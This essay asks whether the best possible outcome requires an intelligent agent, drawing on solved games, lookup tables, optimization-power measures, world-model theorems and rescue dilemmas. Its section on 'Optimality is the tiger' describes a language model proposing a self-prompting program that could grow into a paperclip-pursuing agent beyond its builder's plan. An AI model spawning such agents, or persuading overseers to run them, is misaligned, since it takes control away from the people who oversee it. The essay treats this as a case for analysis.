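In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced that it had solved checkers (draughts), and that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, far too many to examine one by one. The team calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces on the board, about 39 trillion of them, and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. It then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in the database. The search could skip most positions because it needed only one good enough reply to each opposing move. Even so, dozens of computers had been working on the problem, with interruptions,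 since 1989.

For chess, people have built endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with few enough pieces left. In 2012 researchers used the Lomonosov supercomputer at Moscow State University to complete a set for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. It took up about 140 terabytes. The usual method runs backward from the end of the game:

1. List every position that the chosen pieces allow, and mark as lost those in which the player to move is checkmated.
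2. Mark a position as won if the player to move has some move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

A clerk with unlimited time and paper could carry out these steps without any knowledge of chess strategy. Yet a program that looks up its moves in the finished table plays those endings better than any grandmaster. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. The full game has more than 10<sup>40</sup> positions, far too many for this method.

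Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row, shows that different methods can find the same optimum. James Allen and Victor Allis each solved it in 1988, when checking the positions by brute force seemed infeasible. Allis used nine strategic rules that let his program settle many positions without playing them out. By 1995 computers were fast enough for John Tromp to solve the game by brute force. Both methods show that the first player can win by starting in the middle column, so we can't infer from the optimum how much insight went into finding it.

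We can also prove that a best strategy exists without finding it. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, pretend to be the second player, and follow the winning strategy. (If the strategy called for a stone where there already was one, they could place another stone anywhere, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex.) Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the first player must be the one with a winning strategy. This argument works on a board of any size, but it doesn't show where to put the first stone.

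In these proofs, "perfect play" means play that secures the best result a player can guarantee, which may be worse than the best possible outcome. Against a beginner at checkers, the best possible outcome is a win, but a program that plays perfectly may play any move that preserves a draw. A good human player would choose whichever of those moves is most likely to confuse the beginner. To do the same by lookup, the program would need a table of opponents as well as positions.

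### Whose intelligence is it?

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of the lookup table, a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length and kept those in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line from it.

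Block concluded that this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though its side of the conversation is as sensible as a person's. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is nothing more than the ability to respond sensibly to whatever one encounters. The machine is far too large to be practical, but his argument doesn't require it to be. If English carries about one bit of information per letter, as Claude Shannon's experiments suggested, there are around 2<sup>10,000</sup> plausible conversations of 10,000 letters, or roughly 10<sup>3,000</sup>, which is far larger than even the table with 300 features.

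Block attributed the intelligence to his machine's programmers, since they had thought of all the replies. This is plausible for his machine, and it suggests a way to defend the claim that the best outcome requires an intelligent agent. Perhaps an unintelligent thing can produce an optimum only by using the intelligence of whoever built it. The twenty-hole tape would then not be a counterexample, because the engineer did the thinking in advance.

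Many tapes and tables owe their success to an intelligent maker, but not all do. If a mouse chewed a tape and the result happened to be right, the tape would owe nothing to anyone's intelligence. The endgame tables owe a little to human intelligence, since people had to invent the four steps and the computers, but nobody ever thought of most of the moves in them. The builder also doesn't have to be smarter than the user of the table. The people who wrote the endgame programs would lose to their own tables, and many of them would also lose to a grandmaster.

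In each of these cases, something had to pick one option out of a huge number. This can be done by thinking or by trying every option. Someone who can run the twenty choices a million times, and can tell which run went best, will find the best sequence without any insight, but history happens only once, so we can't try every option there.

### Trying again until it works

A time machine would remove that limit. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which isn't sentient and has no plans. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If we set it to accept only heads and then toss a coin, we will see heads, because time resets whenever the coin lands tails.

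The pump can also make outcomes more or less likely without insisting on one. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of an outcome x, and s(x) is the chance that the pump lets it stand, the new probability is

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{P(x)\,s(x)}{\sum_y P(y)\,s(y)}.$$

The sum underneath only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In another of his examples, a mysterious machine spits out money, and the pump lets $10 stand one time in a hundred million and $100 one time in ten million. This makes $100 ten times more likely relative to $10 than it was. If $100 had been a thousand times rarer to begin with, though, $10 would still come out a hundred times as often. To be confident of getting the very best outcome, we have to set the pump to reject everything else, and we have to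 be able to describe that outcome to it. (In the essay, the user asks only for distance between his mother and a burning building, and an explosion supplies it.)

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has used an amended version in which the device takes random actions and resets time whenever they fail to produce the desired outcome. If we connect it to the twenty choices, we will always see the best sequence, as we would with an excellent planner, though we could not reasonably call anything in the device intelligent.

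One commenter objected that the likeliest way out of the loop is the destruction of the machine. Random actions seldom achieve anything difficult, but they can easily break things, and a broken machine can't reset time. We can reply by imagining a sturdier machine, and it is possible to work out how sturdy it has to be. If each pass has a probability p of achieving the outcome and a probability q of destroying the machine first, the chance that the loop ends with the outcome we wanted is

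$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

For the twenty choices, p is about one in a million. The loop succeeds about 99.9% of the time if one pass in a billion destroys the machine, but only about 0.1% of the time if one pass in a thousand does. With 300 choices instead of twenty, p falls to about 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup>, and no machine we could plausibly imagine would be sturdy enough.

The objection is right about the limits of such a device, and Yudkowsky anticipated them, since his original pump suffers a mechanical failure if the requested outcome is too improbable. But the objection doesn't show that success requires intelligence, only that blind tries must take few resources and be safe, and that the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of choices.

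Suppose each right answer among the twenty adds a point to a score we can see. We can start with any sequence, change one answer at a time, and keep the change if the score goes up. This takes at most twenty changes, while random guessing takes about a million sequences. But if the score stays at zero until all twenty answers are right, this method is no better than guessing. How much intelligence a search needs therefore depends a good deal on whether partial success is visible.

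### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to measure how far a process has pushed the world toward a goal, whatever the process is made of. It takes a ranking of outcomes, from better to worse, and a baseline that gives each outcome a probability. Then we ask how likely the baseline was to do at least as well as what actually happened:

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as the actual one}).$$

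The answer is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability of an outcome at least that good under the baseline. If the baseline is a random tape, the best of the 1,048,576 sequences scores 20 bits, any sequence in the top 1,024 scores at least 10, and one halfway down the ranking scores 1.

A lucky outcome can also score high. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, a winning ticket is one in about 14 million, or almost 24 bits. To tell a skilful process from a lucky one, we need to look at many cases. In the 1,000 versions of the twenty choices, the table scores 20 bits every time. A fixed tape might score 20 bits in one version, but it will average about 1.4 bits in the others, the same as guessing, if their rankings are unrelated to it.

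The measure is also defined without reference to agents, and it can be impossible to say which part of a system the bits belong to. If we give the tape-reading machine a random tape instead of the right one, the expected score drops from 20 bits to about 1.4. If we keep the right tape but replace the machine with a coin-tosser, the score drops by just as much. The tape and the machine can't each have contributed nearly all of the bits separately, so the bits belong to the two in combination.

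Evolution is a larger example. Over many generations, populations move reliably toward organisms that survive and reproduce well, and this has produced eyes and wings that would score an enormous number of bits against a random arrangement of the same matter. Yet no organism or other part of the biosphere aims at this result. Evolution also shows how unintelligent search falls short. It usually keeps small changes only if they help immediately, so it can get stuck with a decent design when reaching a much better one would require getting worse first. For example, the vertebrate eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves through the retina, while octopus eyes have none because their wiring runs behind the retina.

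If moving reliably up a ranking were enough to count as optimization, a box of gas would qualify. When the partition between two gases is removed, they move up a ranking of arrangements by how thoroughly mixed they are, without any molecule steering the process. But if the baseline is a random arrangement of the molecules, the mixing scores hardly any bits of optimization, because nearly all arrangements are well mixed. That low score seems right, but it depends on the baseline. Against a baseline in which the gases normally stay apart, the same mixing would score very highly.

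The measure is also limited because it uses only the order of the outcomes, not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose one process produces the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another produces the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. We can't decide which process to prefer from the ranking alone, because we also need to know how much better each outcome is than the next.

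### The tiger and its teeth

A middle case between mindless devices and agents is a system that is good at finding answers but isn't an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about someone who has built such a system, a language model that completes text. The model has no wants, keeps no memories, and can manage only about ten seconds' worth of connected human thought at a time. When the builder asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, its answer is to buy them online. When the builder asks for a better way, it outputs a short program that would prompt the same model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code.

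The builder doesn't run the program. If it had run, it might have crashed, or placed a few dozen orders for paperclips. But it might also have grown. Some of the generated code could have coordinated the rest, kept a database of results and shut down the less effective branches, until the whole collection was pursuing paperclips with far more skill than the model itself had. (Running a language model in a loop of this kind was unusual in 2022. Developers now do it routinely.)

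Nobody had to give the model a desire to build agents. Its training made it good at finding answers that work, and a program that pursues a goal is often one of them. On this view, the danger comes from how good the answers are, and agents are just one of the means they use.

This is mixed evidence for the necessity claim. A system that isn't an agent came up with the plan, but the plan was to create an agent, and that agent would have had to get the paperclips. The model wasn't unintelligent either, since it had to estimate what its program would do, which *Optimality is the tiger* admits is a kind of reasoning about consequences. The story does support the idea that one system can search for an excellent plan while another pursues the goal. The builder could read the plan and reject it, which might have been much harder if the model had wanted the paperclips and tried to persuade the builder.

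A critic of the essay thought that agency and optimization power were clearly not independent on any reasonable definition of the two, and that their independence seemed plausible only because the discussion was so abstract. Whether he is right depends on what optimization power means. If it means the score on one occasion, the tape has 20 bits of it and no agency. If it means the ability to get high scores across many unfamiliar situations with unforeseen obstacles, it is much harder to see how a system could have a lot of it without choosing actions for their expected effects. The critic probably had something like the second definition in mind, which matters more for the long-run future because there are no ready-made tables for it.

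### Ability without a single agent

Even if the best outcome takes superhuman ability, the ability need not belong to one agent. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made a detailed case for this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which people have a large and growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as designing a circuit or checking a proof. Some services develop new ones. Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do for us, including improving AI, although none of them has long-term goals of its own.

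In Drexler's model, a city that wanted a new transport network could use one AI service to produce designs, another to predict the effects of each design, and a third to look for faults in the predictions. Elected officials would choose a design, and other services would help build it. The result might be better than anything people could have planned unaided, but no single system would have planned, chosen and built the network.

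There may be pressure to join the services. Somebody has to break a large job into pieces and handle any work the pieces leave out, and an agent that did this by itself might be faster and cheaper than a committee. A collection of services could also become an agent even if none of its parts is one. The philosopher Christian List counts a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and can act on them together. Some companies arguably meet that standard, and a tightly organized set of services might too. Drexler's model therefore shows that superhuman ability doesn't require a single agent, but not whether people would keep the services from becoming one.

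Bostrom had already described something similar in his 2014 book, although his 1998 definition of superintelligence left out companies and the scientific community. The book defines *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Today's organizations don't meet this standard, but a much larger or better organized network of people and machines might. Bostrom expected such systems to do best on problems that divide easily into parts, such as building a space shuttle, and worse on problems that one mind needs to consider as a whole.

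If a collective superintelligence produced the best possible outcome, that outcome might have required a superintelligence without requiring a superintelligent *agent*. The usual form of the necessity claim conflates these two requirements, and it also conflates finding the optimum with carrying it out. The best of the million sequences exists before anyone looks for it, and a strip of paper can execute it. But finding it may take intelligence when there are too many possibilities to try and only one chance to get it right.

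## When does reliable success require a model of the world?

A punched tape can produce one best outcome by luck, but a system can't rely on luck to succeed in many different situations. Several researchers have tried to prove what a system must contain to succeed in all of them. Their usual answer is a world model, an internal representation that the system can use to predict the effects of actions. How much they have proved depends on how they define success and a model, and both definitions have changed a good deal since 1970.

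The recent theorems measure success by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does, on average, than the best policy available. Suppose a street trader fills her cart each morning with either ice cream or umbrellas. She earns $100 if she has ice cream on a dry day or umbrellas on a wet one, and nothing otherwise. If it rains on 30% of days and she has no forecast, ice cream earns her $70 a day on average and umbrellas earn her $30. Always taking ice cream therefore has a regret of zero, even though she earns nothing on three days in ten, and always taking umbrellas has a regret of $40. If the climate changes and it rains on 80% of days, always taking ice cream has a regret of $60, because it now earns her $20 a day on average and umbrellas would earn her $80.

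### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem on the subject comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a regulator as something that acts on a system to keep disturbances from spoiling the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind, the light and the angle of the bird's flight, and the regulator is whatever in the hunter's brain controls the shot.

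For the theorem itself, they counted regulation as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measured variation by entropy, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and high if many outcomes are equally likely. The proof is short:

1. Take a regulator that has made the entropy as low as it can be. Suppose that, in some state of the system, it sometimes acts in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B.
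2. It could shift some probability toward whichever of A and B is more common overall. This would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy. (Going from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split lowers it from 0.97 bits to 0.88.)
3. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so there can be no such state. In any given state, everything the regulator does must lead to the same outcome.
4. If several actions lead to that outcome, we can drop all but one of them without changing the result. The regulator then has exactly one action for each state of the system.

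Conant and Ashby call this simplified regulator a model of the system because the system's state determines what the regulator does. They admit that other regulators can do equally well without being models in this sense, but these are more complicated than necessary. They also draw the very broad conclusion that a brain which regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

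Under the good regulator theorem's definition, a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room is below 18 degrees would count as a model of the room. A switch stuck at "off" would also count if leaving the heating off were optimal in every state, because it still gives one action for each state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. He added that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it could count as a model by passing on what it receives. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem is therefore no evidence that optimal agents need one.

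Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. An airport where every plane crashes has very predictable outcomes.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that "isomorphism", their technical word for similarity of structure, has so many meanings that it might seem possible to assert anything, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They still believed they had found a definition worth using. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports over 1,700 citations of their paper, and one reader of that explanation worried that many of the citing papers might rely on the title without checking the proof.

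### A regulator that has to remember

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first replaced the goal of low entropy with expected utility and gave the regulator only clues about the system's state. The regulator's best choice then depends only on the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the clues. If two sets of clues give the same posterior, the simplest optimal regulator treats them alike. It behaves as if it had calculated the posterior and then discarded the clues, though it need not actually do so.

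His final version forces the regulator to store something. For example, a forecaster looks at a barometer in the morning and writes a note on a card. In the afternoon, she must use only the card to decide whether to accept a bet that it will rain tomorrow. If the bet is always at even odds, she needs to write only "likely" or "unlikely". But if the odds could be anything, she must write different notes for readings that imply a 20% and a 30% chance of rain, because a bet that would be fair at 25% is worth taking at 30% but not at 20%. If the card should also contain as little as possible, she must write the same note for all readings that imply the same chance of rain. Her notes therefore correspond one-to-one with the possible chances of rain.

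The general proof works the same way and needs four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions. It receives information in more than one batch, so it has to store some for later. It stores no more than it needs. Finally, the later information determines which problem the regulator faces, and the possible problems are varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different choices in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores is an encoding of the posterior.

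This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, but the conditions are strict. A forecaster with a large enough card could copy down the barometer reading and wait to work out a probability until someone offered her a bet.

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple systems that behave like living things, have made many that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This holds even if the agent regulates only its own internal state. The theorem covers many more systems than Conant and Ashby's, but it is about how an observer can describe a system, and we have already seen that an observer can easily describe a rock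 as maximizing a utility function. The theorem is more informative than that, because it requires the system to succeed at a task, but it doesn't show that the system contains a separate part that makes predictions.

### Coping with changed circumstances

The trader from earlier might buy a barometer and learn from experience that it usually rains when the needle is low. That is enough until a child jams the needle at "storm". She will then carry umbrellas in a drought unless she knows that the needle responds to the weather and doesn't cause it. She can't learn this from her records alone, because a world in which needles cause rain could produce the same statistics.

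Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this observation into a theorem. By a causal model they mean a diagram of which things directly influence which others, with the probabilities for each thing given its direct causes. They asked what a system must know if it is to have low regret even after somebody interferes with its surroundings. They assume that:

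- the decision doesn't affect the circumstances that determine its payoff, just as the trader's choice of stock doesn't affect the weather;
- no single decision is best in all circumstances, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn;
- the system copes with interference with any variable, including those it can't observe, and with random mixtures of such interference;
- the system knows which interference has taken place. (This makes its task easier, so whatever it must know here, it must also know if nobody tells it.)

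If the system's choices are always optimal, we can work out the causal model exactly from those choices in almost all environments. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences, such as a change that affects how variable the payoff is but leaves its average the same. If the regret is small but not zero, we get an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret and which may lack some weak causal links.

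The proof works by finding the point at which the system changes its mind. Suppose we want to know how likely the trader thinks rain is when the wind is from the west. We can ask her what she would carry if there were a probability *q* of an ordinary day with a west wind, and otherwise a guarantee of dry weather. If the chance of rain in a west wind is *p*, her overall chance of rain is *qp*, and she should switch from ice cream to umbrellas when this passes one half. If she switches at *q* = 0.625, then

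$$p = \frac{0.5}{0.625} = 0.8.$$

We can do the same for an east wind, this time mixing it with a guarantee of rain if she would normally carry ice cream. If the answer is 0.3, the wind direction affects the rain. Richens and Everitt's procedure works backward in this way from the payoff to its direct causes, then to their causes, and so on. They used it to recover causal models from policies alone in simulations with randomly generated environments.

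They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret. For the tasks they cover, learning to cope with interference therefore takes the same information as learning the causal model. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and can't experiment on them. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

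The theorem's condition is demanding, since this doctor must cope with *every* such change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that a system robust to fewer changes would yield a less complete model. They also expect that the assumption that decisions don't affect circumstances could be dropped, but their proof uses it. This assumption is awkward when applied to the best possible outcome, because anything that produces a good future does so by changing the circumstances.

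### Coping with new goals

A later theorem deals with actions that change the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues asked what a system must know if people can give it many different goals in one environment. They were partly responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

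The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the system can get from any state to any other. The system sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

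Richens and colleagues treat regret as a proportion. A policy has a failure rate of at most δ (delta) if, for every goal up to a certain depth,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success under the best policy}).$$

If the best policy could achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the system must achieve it at least 72% of the time. This assumes only that the system succeeds that often, not that it is rational or that it plans.

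They then show how to extract the environment's probabilities from the system's choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability *p* on each push, and we want to find *p*. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times, or push it ten times and have it open more than *k* times. Its first action must show which one it is trying for, say by flashing a green light for "at most" or a red one for "more". We repeat this for each *k* and look for the point where the robot switches from red to green.

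Suppose the door opens 70% of the time. In 10 pushes, the chance of seven or fewer openings is about 62%, and the chance of six or fewer is only 35%, so a robot with no regret switches at *k* = 7. To estimate *p*, we subtract one half from the switching point and divide by the number of pushes, which gives 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. We can get these estimates without the robot ever pushing the door.

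A less reliable robot gives a vaguer answer. With ten pushes and a δ of 0.1, it still has to switch at 7. With a δ of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. In general, if *p̂* is the estimate of *p*,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here *n* is the depth of the goals, and pushing the door ten times corresponds to a depth of 21 (a sub-goal for the light, and two for each push). For an event that happens half the time, the bound gives these maximum errors:

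| Goal depth *n* | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper cuts the maximum error to a tenth. If a system succeeds even a tenth as often as the best policy on goals with a thousand sub-goals, it must have quite accurate probabilities somewhere in its policy. For long goals and very small δ, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster, like δ/√*n* + 1/*n*. A system with no regret (δ = 0) therefore becomes ten times as accurate when its goals become ten times as deep.

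Rare events are an exception. If an event happens one time in a thousand, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.005, nearly five times the event's probability. The system could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard, which would matter a good deal if the event were a disaster.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be worked out from a policy that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its very next action. Such a policy only has to pick the action most likely to achieve the goal, which it can do without containing any information about how likely success is. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so observing the policy's choices can't rule out such a world or reveal anything about its probabilities.

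An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for systems that had learned from 500 steps of random wandering to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The error fell even though every system failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the systems were built with explicit world models, which were hidden from the procedure. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but doesn't test whether systems built without one acquire one.

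Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, but not whether the system uses that model to plan. They still conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning no way to train one without it learning how its environment works. They also point out that this makes general competence at least as hard to acquire as an accurate model, so success may not be guaranteed where the world is too complicated to model.

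Coping with new circumstances requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. A system can know exactly how likely each action is to lead to both a low barometer needle and rain without knowing which causes the other. It can then pursue any goal in its usual surroundings, but it may go wrong when the needle jams.

Researchers have begun to extend the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers settings in which the system cannot see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) focuses on robust decisions under uncertainty. It is part of a wider search for "selection theorems", which are results about what any system that passes some performance test must be like.

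*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops a language model for simulating the environments that AI agents work in, cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and describes world modelling as a missing piece in research on such agents. Developing a separate world model may be good engineering, but the theorem only partly supports it. A system general enough to meet the theorem's conditions already has a model in its policy. If a system isn't that general, the theorem doesn't show that a separate model would help.

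### Tapes, tables and planners

So far "agent" has meant almost anything with a good policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter definition: roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper also gives a procedure for identifying agents from data about how the parts of a system respond to changes.

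Under the rough version, the tape in the tape-reading machine isn't an agent, whoever or whatever made the holes. If somebody swaps the machine's wires so that a hole now means "no", the tape still has the same holes and every answer is wrong. The engineer who punched the tape may well be an agent, since she would have punched the opposite holes if she had known about the wires.

A lookup table is a less clear case. If it has a row for the swapped wires and somebody tells it to use that row, its answers change in the right way, but it adapts only to changes its makers listed. A planner predicts the result of each possible sequence and picks the best, so nobody has to list the change in advance, but it still needs information about the change. Without that information, it fails just as the tape does. Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by describing agents as systems that would change their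 behaviour if they *knew* that the consequences of their actions had changed.

Kenton and colleagues' test can tell the planner from the tape, but not from a table with a row for every possible change, because the planner and the table would behave identically.

### The agent structure problem

The same is true of the 2025 theorem. We could write down the right action for every goal and every history in a huge table, then query it about sticky doors. The table's choice would switch from red to green at the right point, and we could extract the probabilities from it. The table would contain a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, though nothing in it makes predictions.

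No such table could fit in the universe, so perhaps we can ignore it. The *agent structure problem* is whether we can then infer from a program's agent-like behaviour that it has an agent-like structure, which usually means a world model, something that ranks outcomes, and a process that uses both to choose actions. We can exclude such tables by limiting the program's length. A short program has no room for a separate row for every situation, so if it does well in most situations, it must be exploiting some pattern.

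Describing the rules of a world and a goal once often takes much less space than listing what to do in every situation. For example, a program that works out perfect chess endgame moves from the rules would take up a few pages, far less than the endgame tables. If this pattern holds generally, as it might well, short programs that do well in a wide range of situations will tend to contain rules, goals and some way of searching.

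But a short program can also exploit a pattern without modelling what produces it, as the twenty wires from sensors to outputs do. A fielder can catch a high ball by adjusting her running speed to keep her angle of gaze constant, without working out where the ball will land. Each of these rules works for one kind of task, and a defender of agent structure can reply, probably correctly, that no collection of them would work for every task.

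## Would a superintelligent agent achieve the best possible outcome?

A superintelligent agent would presumably have an excellent model of the world. It might not be trying to bring about the best outcome, since intelligence and goals can vary independently, but suppose that it is. Whether it would succeed depends on what "possible" means, and there are at least four things it could mean:

- An outcome is *physically possible* if the laws of physics allow it.
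- It is *causable* if some sequence of the agent's actions would bring it about, whether or not the agent could know which sequence.
- It is *choosable* if the agent, with the knowledge and computing power it has, could find a plan for it and have good reason to pick that plan.
- It is *securable* if the agent can bring it about given what others will do.

A clinic keeps its savings in a safe. The safe could physically hold ten million dollars, but donors gave only one million, and nothing the treasurer does today can change that. The door has a six-digit code. She could easily press the right six keys, so opening that lock is causable, but she has forgotten the code and has only three tries, so it is hardly choosable. A second lock needs a key held by a colleague, who will turn it only if he expects her to spend the money well. A cleverer treasurer might work out that the founder used his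 daughter's birthday as the code, and might win the colleague over, but she still wouldn't find ten million dollars in the safe.

Strictly speaking, the results of the treasurer's actions already depend on what the colleague will do. His choice deserves separate treatment because it depends on what he expects her to do, while the code stays the same whatever anyone expects.

If "possible" means physically possible, no agent will succeed. An outcome is a complete course of events, and the best one that physics allows probably has a better past than ours, such as one without the Black Death. If "possible" means choosable by the agent, success is too easy to require superintelligence. Any agent that makes perfect use of what it knows will make the best choice open to it, even if it knows and can do no more than a mouse.

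### The best email

In an online discussion of superintelligence, someone suggested that the action with the best results might be to send a strange email that sets off a chain of events the sender could never have foreseen. For example, a stranger who receives 200 characters of gibberish could spend nine seconds puzzling over it, miss her train, and start talking on the platform to someone who later helps her cure malaria.

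Anybody with a keyboard could send that email, so sending it is causable. But with an alphabet of 30 symbols there are about 10<sup>295</sup> possible emails of that length, and an agent would have to predict how each would affect the rest of history to pick the right one. The person who suggested the example didn't expect a superintelligence to manage this. They used "superintelligent" to mean "optimal", but only in the sense of an optimal way of thinking and learning, which needn't always lead to the best action.

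More computing power would help only up to a point, because some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences in how they start grow quickly into large ones. If an error in a forecast doubles every *d* days, starts at size *e*, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size *E*, then the forecast is useful for

$$T = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e}\right) \text{ days.}$$

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends it by about twenty days, and extending it by a year would require measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times more accurate. Real weather may be even harder to predict, because the smallest disturbances seem to grow fastest. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expects that AI probably can't forecast the weather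 much further ahead than people can.

Chaos also lets an agent cause more outcomes. If small differences died away, a strange email would have no lasting effect. In a chaotic world a tiny action can change history, but that sensitivity also prevents anyone from knowing which tiny action to take.

An agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. A roofer can keep a house dry without knowing when it will rain, and a driver can stay in her lane by correcting small errors as they appear, without predicting every gust of wind. A superintelligent agent could probably do a great deal this way, such as keeping a population healthy without forecasting each infection. But this only works for results that many different courses of events could lead to. If the best outcome depends on details like who happens to meet whom on a platform, these methods won't reliably produce it.

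### Ten miners

An agent that can't know which action is best may do well to choose one that it knows is not the best. The standard example is a rescue, which Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the miner lowest down drowns. With even odds on where the miners are, the numbers saved are:

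| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Nearly everyone agrees that the rescuers should block neither shaft. But that choice rules out the best outcome, in which all ten miners live, while a reckless guess about which shaft to block has an even chance of achieving it. Over a thousand such floods, a team that always guessed would achieve the best outcome about 500 times and save about 5,000 people, while one that always left both shafts open would never achieve it but would save 9,000.

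So if we judged agents by how often they achieved the best outcome, we would prefer the team that let 4,000 more people drown.

A superintelligent rescuer would do better mainly by knowing more. It might infer from vibrations in the rock that the miners are probably in shaft A. If the probability is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, which is more than nine only if *p* is above 0.9. A rescuer that was 85% sure should therefore still leave both shafts open and lose one miner. Perfect knowledge would save only one more miner than leaving both open.

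G. E. Moore thought that we ought to do whatever is in fact best, and that we may say we ought to do something if it is probably best. But this doesn't help the rescuers, who know that blocking neither shaft isn't the best action given all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the example of a blind crossing on a country road. There is probably no car coming, so speeding through is probably best, but it would still be a terrible decision. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be sensible, even with the same odds and ranking of results.

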